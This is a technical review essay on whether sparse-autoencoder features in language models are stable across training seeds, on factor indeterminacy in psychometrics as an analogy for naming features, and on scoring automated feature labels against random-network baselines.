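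These percentages depend heavily on the settings. With 64 features active per token, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features in an SAE on a small Pythia model had matches in both of two other runs. With 256 active, only 3.4% did. Most features in that SAE had stopped activating, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Barez and colleagues summarise the field by saying that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes. Applying that or any other figure to an SAE that nobody has retrained would be a mistake.

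### What the unstable features do

Unstable features are less important to the model on average. Gerasimov and colleagues set some features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often and more weakly. Removing the unstable ones still barely affected reconstruction or next-word prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

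Stable and unstable features also have different labels. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar negations. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the labels, it sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy. A label about spelling is therefore weak evidence that the feature will not reappear in a second training run.

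Averages like these could hide a very important feature that is rarely active. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found that the least active features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most active. An auditor looking for signs of a hidden loyalty is probably looking for a rarely active feature, the kind least likely to reappear.

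### Same direction, different behaviour

Matching by direction can also be too lenient, because it can pair features that are active on different inputs. Nelson and colleagues found that matched features of ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of features active on a given token overlapped by only 0.40. However, Lim and colleagues found that when matched features passed the 0.7 threshold, their activation strengths typically correlated at 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best candidates were essentially uncorrelated.

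Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on the network. In two image models, Li removed a feature from one SAE's description of a layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in output. Li then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of all matched pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. None passed when the second SAE had random directions.

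A formula in the paper shows why 0.7 is a weak standard for this purpose. At the layer where the removal takes place, the squared difference between what two features contribute, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ measures how well their strengths agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features that are active on the same inputs at the same strengths have r = ρ = 1. If they also have c = 0.7, the error is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, well above the 0.25 that Li allows. The rule that best predicted a pass from directions alone required a cosine of at least 0.96 between the features' directions and 0.71 between their encoder weights.

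### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

When a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may have missed the part of activation space that the feature covered, or it may cover that part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They identified the subspace (the set of all combinations of a limited number of directions) that the unstable features from one run mainly occupy. The same subspace also accounted for most of the unstable features in other runs, although individual features rarely matched.

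They then built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features the SAEs learned for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the plane itself reappeared. The spark condition predicts this, because 20 features in one plane keep the dictionary's spark at 3 or below, which is far too low when eight features are active at a time.

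The result closely resembles rotation in factor analysis, where "general ability" and "verbal minus spatial" span the same plane as "verbal" and "spatial". The analyst picks the axes in factor analysis, but the random starting point seems to determine them in an SAE, and nobody notices without a second run. SAE features can also be uneven mixtures of one another, so they can vary more than a strict rotation allows.

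A direction's name implies that one number, the feature's strength, measures how much of something is present. A plane needs two numbers, so its name has to cover everything that varies across it, as "colour" covers red and green. Claims about the plane should also hold for any choice of axes. For example, the student who scored 1 on both of the original factors scored 1.41 and 0 after rotation. The student's distance from the average is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 in both cases, but "exactly average on spatial ability" is true only for one choice of axes.

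The subspace in GPT-2 is too large to name. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features fill about 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or at least 450. Equally large sets of stable features fill about 80%. Unrelated subspaces that large would overlap a good deal, so the recurrence is less striking than it was in the plane. To find something a person could name, researchers would have to divide the subspace into small pieces and show that each piece recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

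### Larger dictionaries and curved concepts

Features change with the size of the dictionary as well as with the seed. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features by adding individual features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768.

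Many features in large dictionaries turned out to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first to break them down. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of such parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts accounted for about 55% of the variance in the original directions. They aren't necessarily final either, since they come from another SAE whose size somebody chose.

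A feature's name applies at a certain level of detail. A small dictionary might have one feature for chemistry, while a large one has a feature for each element. Neither set of names is wrong, but a reappearance rate measured at one dictionary size is not evidence of the rate at the other.

The curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues found may also make features unstable, because SAEs trained from different seeds may cover the same curve with different sets of features. The SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B covered a curve with many partly redundant features, each active on part of it, although an SAE could in principle use a small, fixed group of features that are all active together. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the final digit and others to the decade. "Years ending in 7" would be a reasonable label for one of them, but it would not show that the feature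 belongs to a group that represents the curve together.

Cosine similarity is a poor way to find such groups, because features that cover neighbouring parts of a curve can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues' search by joint activity worked better. It also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracks how imprecise or uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. If groups like these recur across seeds, a test that pairs single features will underestimate how much two dictionaries have in common.

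### Making dictionaries more stable

The simplest remedy is to report stability. Song and colleagues want researchers to publish the average cosine between matched features alongside reconstruction error, and Barez and colleagues make a similar recommendation. Some studies already do this, including *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks that solve physics equations and gives the average for three seeds next to the value for two random dictionaries. Lim and colleagues offer a check that needs only one training run once it has been fitted to SAEs with known stability. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

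A different type of SAE can also help, usually at some cost to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
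| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia 160M, where TopK reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This may be partly because they averaged over every feature, including the many in their standard SAE that were hardly ever active.

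Jedryszek and Crook (2026) changed the training itself. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, they added a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of features common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving some 1,700 features out of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same features. Still, the number of shared features rose from under about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,700), so the share didn't rise only because the total shrank.

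Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder in *Beyond SAEs*. Their method searches for the best feature strengths separately for each activation, which takes more computation than the encoder's single weighted sum and cut-off. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. On real language and image models, agreement across seeds was higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for strengths.

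Researchers can also pool several runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes methods that combine the features of several SAEs into one larger dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained about as much variance. Some of its features became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that reconstruction benefits from a few directions that don't recur.

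Researchers disagree about whether stability should be the goal. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Song and colleagues reply that a description is more useful when its parts are stable, and Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" for some applications.

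Whether a feature needs to reappear in a second training run depends on what its label is for. A company that monitors its model with one fixed dictionary needs labels that describe the features in that dictionary, whether or not another seed would produce the same ones. But "the model has a feature for deception" is a claim about the model itself, and a feature that disappears when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed is poor evidence for it.

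### Features that recur for the wrong reason

A feature can also recur because every run has the same bias. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features would describe it correctly, with two active for each object. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the strengths total 2. A single "blue square" feature halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises the total strength, which favours the combination under every seed, so "blue square" could reappear in every run even though the network has no such unit.

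Training runs can share more than the training objective. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Features that seemed to match across layers in Gemma Scope may have done so partly because of the shared seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

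Some evidence suggests that the method doesn't create all of the stability. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. In artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that dictionaries which agreed more across seeds were closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. But their artificial features were active independently of one another, whereas every coloured shape has both a colour and a shape. Neither result rules out a bias like the one behind "blue square", which divides real structure in the activations in the wrong way.

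Replication in psychology has the same weakness. In the four-test example, varimax would produce "verbal" and "spatial" factors with each new sample of students but never "general ability", because its formula is biased against general factors.

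## Working out how far the data fix an unseen variable

Even if a factor analyst has settled the rotation, knows every loading exactly, and finds the same factors in each new sample of students, the analyst still can't calculate how much verbal ability a particular student has, because many different sets of factor scores fit the same test scores and loadings. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy. It matters for naming because two variables that fit equally well can rank the students quite differently, so it isn't clear which one the name refers to.

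### Three scores and four unknowns

Take three tests that each load 0.5 on a single factor. With only one factor, there is nothing to rotate. For each student, the model gives three equations:

x₁ = 0.5f + e₁

x₂ = 0.5f + e₂

x₃ = 0.5f + e₃

We know the three test scores on the left but not the factor score f or the three unique parts, so we have three equations and four unknowns. Testing another student adds three equations and four unknowns. In general, p tests give p equations for each student, with m common factors and p unique parts to find. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, stresses that this is not a sampling problem, since it would remain even if the analyst tested the entire population.

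The model also requires f to have a variance of 1, and f and the unique parts to be uncorrelated. These conditions might seem to supply the missing equation, but they apply to the population as a whole and leave each student's score open. To see this, start with the best prediction of f from the tests, which in this case is the student's average score. Its variance is only 0.5, so it varies too little to be the factor. Now toss a coin for each student, adding 0.71 to the average for heads and subtracting 0.71 for tails. The new variable has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.5 with each test, as the loadings require. Subtracting half of it from each test score leaves three unique parts that are uncorrelated with it and with one another. It therefore meets every condition for being the factor. (If the model also requires normal distributions, a random draw from a normal distribution can replace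 the coin.)

A second version of the factor adds 0.71 for tails and subtracts it for heads. Suppose one student scores 1 on every test and tosses heads, while another scores 0.5 on every test and tosses tails. The first student has the higher factor score in the first version (1.71 against −0.21) but the lower one in the second (0.29 against 1.21). Both versions reproduce all six test scores exactly, because the unique parts offset the change in the factor.

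The arbitrary part of a factor can be any variable that is uncorrelated with the tests, rescaled to the right variance, such as the result of a coin toss. Nobody thinks that verbal ability includes a coin toss, but the test scores and loadings neither support nor contradict that belief. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) gives an example in which two versions of an ability fit the data equally well, though one has a symmetric distribution and the other is highly skewed. Only the skewed version suggests that a small group of people have an exceptional amount of the ability.

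The average without the arbitrary part cannot be the factor, because a student's deviations from their own average always add up to zero. Anyone who is above their average on one test must be below it on another, so the leftover parts correlate (at −0.5 in this example), but the model requires them to be uncorrelated. Johnson proves more generally that no weighted sum of the tests can be a common factor. The analyst therefore has to choose between a variable that fully explains the correlations and one that the tests determine.

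### Guttman's index

Every version of a factor has the form

f = f̂ + u

Here f̂ is the best prediction from the tests, which is the same in every version, and u is the arbitrary part. Let ρ be the multiple correlation of the factor with the tests, which is the correlation between f and f̂. Then f̂ has a variance of ρ², and u has a variance of 1 − ρ². Two versions differ most when their arbitrary parts are exact opposites, as in f̂ + u and f̂ − u. Both have a variance of 1, so their correlation is the variance of f̂ minus the variance of u:

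ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

The psychometrician Louis Guttman published this index in 1955. When ρ² is below one half, the index is negative, so people who score high on one version may tend to score low on another.

For a single factor, ρ² follows from the loadings. Give each test a weight of λ/(1 − λ²), so that tests with high loadings and little unique variance count most. The weighted sum of the tests then equals S times f, plus noise from the unique parts, where

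S = Σⱼ λⱼ² / (1 − λⱼ²)

The variance of the noise also comes to S. The factor therefore accounts for S² out of a total variance of S² + S, and dividing one by the other gives

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

No other weights give the factor a larger share. Each of the three tests that load 0.5 contributes 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so S is 1 and ρ² is 0.5. The index is then 0, so the two coin-toss versions are uncorrelated.

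| Number of tests | Loadings | S | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | All 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.86 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 4 | All 0.7 | 3.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 20 | All 0.5 | 6.67 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 57 | All 0.5 | 19.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The second row is Johnson's example. Twenty mediocre tests fix the unseen variable only somewhat better than four good ones, and it takes 57 mediocre tests to guarantee that any two versions of the variable correlate at 0.9 or more.

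Rules for naming factors can be much more lenient than this. The study of psychiatric symptoms in the first section named a factor if at least four items had loadings above 0.30. Real factors often have some items with much higher loadings, but a factor with only four items, all loading at 0.30, would have a ρ² of 0.28 and an index of −0.43. A factor with four loadings just above 0.30 could therefore be named even though two versions of it could be negatively correlated.

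Johnson points out that many correlations in intelligence research lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and that if ρ does too, the index lies between −0.82 and −0.28. That range seems too pessimistic for most test batteries, because ρ combines the information from all the tests. For example, three tests that each load 0.6 on a factor correlate with one another at only 0.36, but their ρ is already 0.79.

The index also describes the worst case, in which the arbitrary parts of two versions are opposite. If those parts are unrelated, the versions correlate at ρ², which is 0.5 for the three tests. But two versions with a fairly high correlation can still differ in important ways. The distribution of scores could have one peak in one version and two in the other, which would matter to someone asking whether people divide into those who have an ability and those who lack it.

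### One unknown variable or infinitely many

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), the psychologist Charles Spearman argued for g, the general factor of intelligence. The mathematician Edwin Wilson reviewed the book the following year and pointed out that many different variables could serve as g. Wilson had already tried to explain the problem at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him.

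In the 1930s, the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio divided g into a part that the tests determine and a part that they don't, and showed that the second part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Guttman later extended this to several correlated factors. By then, most psychologists had forgotten the problem. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, describes how the early discussion disappeared as methods with several factors became popular. The psychometrician Peter Schönemann revived it in the 1970s, and many of the old arguments returned, but practice changed little. Johnson notes that popular statistical software still reports f̂ as a person's "factor score", with no standard way to show the uncertainty from the part that the tests don't determine.

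In the 1980s, the statistician David Bartholomew argued that this was just ordinary uncertainty. In his view, there is one factor, which nobody can observe, and the tests narrow each student's value to a posterior distribution, the values that remain plausible given the scores. If everything is normally distributed, the posterior for the student who scored 1 on all three tests has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so there is a 95% probability that the student's factor score lies between −0.4 and 2.4.

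The best argument for Bartholomew's position is that other measurements also leave some uncertainty. A cheap thermometer may leave a patient's temperature uncertain by a degree, but the patient still has only one temperature. Defenders of factor analysis add that anyone who rejects factors because they are indeterminate would also have to reject almost all psychological measurement, including item response theory, a standard way of scoring large exams.

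The psychometrician Michael Maraun replied in 1996 that satisfying the model's equations is the only criterion for being a common factor, and that infinitely many variables meet it. People who speak of "the" factor behind the scores have added the idea of a hidden entity, which the equations don't contain. If this is right, the comparison with a thermometer fails, because we know what temperature is independently of thermometer readings. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the uncertainty. He denies that this solves the problem, because the most plausible value, f̂, still varies too little to satisfy the model.

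Which side is right seems to depend on what else we know about the factor. In Steiger's example, the number of fire engines sent to a house fire correlates with the damage because both depend on the size of the fire. If a factor analysis of fire records produced a factor called "size of fire", Bartholomew's account would be reasonable, because each fire has a size that someone could have measured in another way. The name would add information that the correlations lack. "Verbal ability" adds much less if it only summarises the tests with the highest loadings, because every version of the factor has the same loadings. A name can reduce the indeterminacy only if people can identify what it refers to without relying on the tests.

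Even Bartholomew's intervals require knowing the shape of the arbitrary part. Johnson suggests instead using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. With three tests loading 0.5, the margin around f̂ grows from about ±1.4 to ±3.2. The factor has a standard deviation of 1, so an interval that wide rules out little.

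### Adding more tests

Piaggio's result suggests that enough tests would make the problem negligible. Peeters proves a general version for several factors, which may be correlated, without requiring normal distributions. The three symptoms of indeterminacy disappear together: the uncertainty about each score goes to zero, f̂ takes on the distribution that the model assumes for the factor, and all versions of the factor become the same.

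In the one-factor case, adding tests is enough only if S grows without limit. Suppose the first test contributes 1/3 to S and each new one contributes half as much as the one before. S then never exceeds 2/3, so the index stays below −0.2 however many tests the analyst adds. Peeters excludes such cases by requiring each factor to affect a fixed share of the variables, with loadings that never fall below some minimum after adjusting for noise. Peeters also requires the number of factors to stay finite.

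Under these conditions, any finite number of tests leaves some indeterminacy if every test has a unique part. A test with no unique part is called a Heywood case, and in a one-factor model it would be the factor itself. *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* extends Guttman's proof to Heywood cases and states exactly when a finite set of tests determines the factors.

Steiger objects that appeals to an infinite supply of tests are circular, because only tests that measure the same factor would help and the analyst has no independent way to identify them. If a later study with more tests finds the same loadings, it reduces the indeterminacy only as far as its own tests allow. If it finds different loadings, the analyst can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain.

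Johnson shows how this affects the name. Suppose that four puzzles about rotating objects produce a factor called "mental rotation". The analyst adds a fifth test, which asks people to work out where they are in a town after a series of turns. The new factor is less indeterminate, but it might be the same ability measured better, or a broader one that should be called "spatial reasoning". Johnson suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about which it is.

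The circularity is less of a problem when researchers already have thousands of measurements for each case, as in high-resolution imaging. Peeters recommends the factor model for such data and doubts that it suits traditional psychological surveys. Peeters also argues that an adequate model with a successful projection justifies believing in a factor, whether or not anyone can describe it in words, and that describing a factor doesn't explain it or show that it exists. But a large number of variables doesn't by itself show that the model is adequate. The analyst still has to show this, which is the harder part of the argument.

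### Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders

A similar problem appears in the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a set of unseen variables. For each variable, its encoder gives a probability distribution over possible values rather than a single value. Each variable also has a prior, the distribution assumed before any input is given, which is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for a variable whatever the input is, so that variable carries no information about the input.

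In the one-factor model, the posterior has a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ² is 0, this variance is 1 and the posterior is the same as the prior. Posterior collapse is thus the extreme case of factor indeterminacy, with an index of −1. Researchers have usually blamed collapse on the training objective, on optimisation that gets stuck at a poor solution, or on decoders flexible enough to ignore the unseen variables. Peeters argues that it reflects indeterminacy instead, because the factor model can collapse even though its posterior is exact. This is a good argument that collapse can happen without any fault in training. It doesn't show how much of the collapse in real networks comes from indeterminacy, since those networks are not linear and their training does have these faults.

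Peeters expects the problem to get worse in generative models with several layers of unseen variables, because each layer has fewer variables below it to determine its values. Higher-order factors in psychology have the same weakness. In the four-test example, the two oblique factors correlate at 0.51. If an analyst adds a general factor above them that loads equally on both, S is 2 × 0.51/0.49 = 2.08 and the index is 0.35. This calculation assumes we know everyone's verbal and spatial factor scores exactly, but the four tests don't determine those either.

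### What carries over to a feature's strength

An SAE's encoder computes exactly one strength for each feature from a given activation. Steiger similarly distinguishes factors from components, which are weighted sums of the tests, as in principal components analysis. Components "remain within the test space", while factors must go beyond it. A feature's strength is like a component in this respect, although the cut-off at zero means it isn't strictly a weighted sum. Factor indeterminacy therefore doesn't affect the statement "this feature had a strength of 8 on this token", even if a second training run would produce a dictionary without that feature.

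A label usually suggests more than this. "Deception", for example, suggests that the feature's strength measures a property of the text or a variable the network uses. The strength is then only indirect evidence of that property or variable, so Guttman's arithmetic applies again. Suppose a feature's strength correlates at 0.7 with human ratings of how deceptive each passage is. Another property, such as how much a passage resembles dialogue from a novel, could also correlate at 0.7 with the strength. The two properties could be unrelated, since 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02. If both correlations were 0.9, the properties would have to correlate at 0.62 or more. A label can therefore predict a feature's strength fairly well even when a label with a quite different meaning predicts it equally well.

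Researchers have a remedy here that factor analysts lack, because people can rate passages for both deception and resemblance to fiction. They can test whether the feature activates on deceptive passages that don't resemble fiction, and on fictional dialogue in which nobody deceives anyone. Until someone does this, the choice between the two labels is open. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) argues that indeterminacy blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to measure, and that psychologists should treat it as measurement uncertainty, which the physical sciences consider a crucial characteristic of any measurement. By that standard, a strength of 8 needs a margin of error when it is used to measure deception, even though it is the exact value the SAE computed.

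A claim about the network's "true" variables is harder to check, because nobody can observe them except in artificial data, where researchers put them there. If superposition is real, the counting problem also returns, since an activation with 768 numbers may represent thousands of variables. Sparsity can solve this problem because it allows only a few variables to be active in each activation, whereas the factor model constrains correlations across the whole population and leaves each student's score undetermined. If the dictionary is correct and meets the spark condition, only one such sparse set of strengths can produce each activation.

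Peeters's theorem on when the true variables are determinate assumes that the number of factors stays finite while the number of observed variables grows without limit. An SAE's dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers, so it is much closer to the opposite case. The theorem therefore doesn't make the true variables determinate just because activations are long lists of numbers.

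A student's verbal ability may include something that the tests miss but that affects how the student does elsewhere. In an ordinary language model, by contrast, the layers after a given point receive only the activations at that point, for the current token and earlier ones. Those activations therefore fully determine any variable the later layers use. Which function of the activations they use remains uncertain, and the encoder's weighted sum with a cut-off is only one candidate.

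## Writing a label and scoring it against random baselines

A label is a hypothesis about which inputs activate a feature, so researchers can test it on inputs that were not used to write it. Language models now do most of the writing and scoring. Recent experiments show that partly random features can score almost as well as fully trained ones. This makes it hard to defend treating a high score as evidence that the network has learned the concept in the label, as many studies do.

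### From examples to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated labelling in their 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They labelled single neurons, and other researchers later applied the method to SAE features.

The labelling model writes its label after reading texts that activate the feature. A label based only on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. In *DECODE*, a study of how automated labelling fails, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided each feature's examples into four bands by strength and took five from each.

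A second model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict how the feature responds to new texts. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that need less in 2024. In detection scoring, the scorer reads a mixture of texts and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether those words activated the feature. Guessing scores about 0 on simulation and 0.5 on the other two.

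Suppose a feature responds to verbs that give an instruction, most strongly in recipes, and a model labels it "cooking". Here are ten new texts:

| | Text | Real strength | Does "cooking" fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fold the egg whites into the batter. | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | Simmer the stock for an hour. | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | Whisk the butter with the sugar. | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Drain the beans. | 4 | Yes |
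| 5 | Sand the shelf with fine paper. | 2 | No |
| 6 | The bistro serves a good onion soup. | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | The match ended in a draw. | 0 | No |
| 8 | Her train was late again. | 0 | No |
| 9 | The court dismissed the appeal. | 0 | No |
| 10 | May was wetter than usual. | 0 | No |

A scorer that relies on the label gets eight of the ten texts right, missing text 5 and wrongly including text 6, so the detection score is 0.8. For simulation, assume the scorer predicts one strength for each whole text, 8 if the text is about cooking and 0 if it isn't. The correlation between the predicted and real strengths is 0.72.

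For fuzzing, we can make two copies of each of the first five texts, marking the verb in one copy and a noun in the other ("Fold" and "batter", for example). The label gives no reason to prefer the verb to the noun, so the scorer accepts both copies of texts 1 to 4, rejects both copies of text 5, and gets five of its ten answers right.

| | "Cooking" | "Verbs that tell the reader to do something" |
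| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Detection | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

"Cooking" does fairly well on two of the three tests, although it misses what the feature responds to. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high detection score with a low fuzzing score means the label describes the context but overlooks a pattern in the individual words.

### Testing labels by experiment

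In the basic method, the labelling model gets no feedback on whether its label is right. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns labelling into a series of experiments. A language model reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four alternative labels. For each label, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, and a program runs the text through the network and measures the feature's activation. The model then accepts the label, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different text. If several labels remain, the final description can include all of them.

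One feature had the public label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The texts that SAGE wrote with "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all, so the new label covers only "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. It didn't activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door, so the new label excludes the everyday meaning of "lock".

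Han and colleagues compared these labels with those from Neuronpedia's standard method, using GPT-5 for both. They measured generative accuracy, which is how reliably new texts written from a label activate the feature, and predictive accuracy, which is how well the label predicts the feature's response to existing texts. Generative accuracy improved in all twelve layers they tested, for example from 0.12 to 0.67 in one layer of an open OpenAI model. Predictive accuracy improved much less, from 0.52 to 0.68 in that layer and not at all in one layer of another model. They tested only ten features per layer, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern suggests that a vague label can predict responses to existing texts fairly well and still be a poor guide to what activates the feature.

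*SAEExplainer* uses the same kind of feedback to train the labelling model. This model receives the feature's direction, added to its own activations, and learns to describe it. It first learns to imitate existing labels. Then it writes several candidate labels for each feature, another model writes texts to fit each candidate, and each candidate is scored by how strongly its texts activate the feature in the target network. Training teaches the labelling model to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored lower. After two rounds, its labels reached 46% generative accuracy in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for Neuronpedia's best ones.

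The new labels are also more specific. One feature's default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text written to fit it did not activate the feature. The trained model labeled the feature as the programming language Dart and some of its components, and a text based on that label activated the feature more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records. A measure of how often features with dissimilar directions get similar labels fell from 15.9% to 3.7%.

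The training reward depends only on the single strongest activation that a label produces, so a label could earn the full reward by naming the feature's strongest trigger and leaving out everything else. This may be why the trained model didn't lead on every measure. In another layer of Gemma-2-9B, labels from GPT-5 and Claude were slightly better at describing which inputs activate a feature (86% against 84%).

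### The case for null tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of control. A null test runs the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights, and checks whether the result disappears. Suppose we do this with B random networks. The p-value is

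p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 20 random networks match the real network's score, p = 4/21 = 0.19, which is weak evidence that the real network is special. If none do, p = 1/21 = 0.048, so 20 random networks are just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model from Google, by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers did far better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of a review's sentiment shows in which words it contains, and that information can survive a pass through random layers.

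A trained network can pass such a test. The same paper predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia 160M. The initial token representations already accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers kept it clearly higher. This baseline kept the trained token representations and randomised only the layers after them, so it tested what those layers add, whereas randomising everything would have tested whether training matters at all. Researchers who report a random baseline should therefore specify what they randomised.

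### Labels for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null test on feature labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As another control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual representation, with fresh noise every time the token appeared. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

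In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. This partly agrees with an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite, in which label scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

It may seem strange that an untrained network has features anyone can label. But even in a random network, a token gets the same representation each time it appears, so information about which word is present passes into the later layers. Heap and colleagues also point out that multiplying by random weights preserves sparse structure. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then random weights W turn it into

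Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same. An SAE trained on the output could recover strengths that reflect the structure of the text, even though the network has learned nothing. In some of the paper's experiments, small random networks even made the data look sparser. The paper does not establish which of these effects explains the scores.

The features of random networks are mostly simple. One was active on the word "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "tasks". To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the tokens that activate a feature and calculated the entropy of how its activation is spread among them:

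H = −Σ p log₂ p

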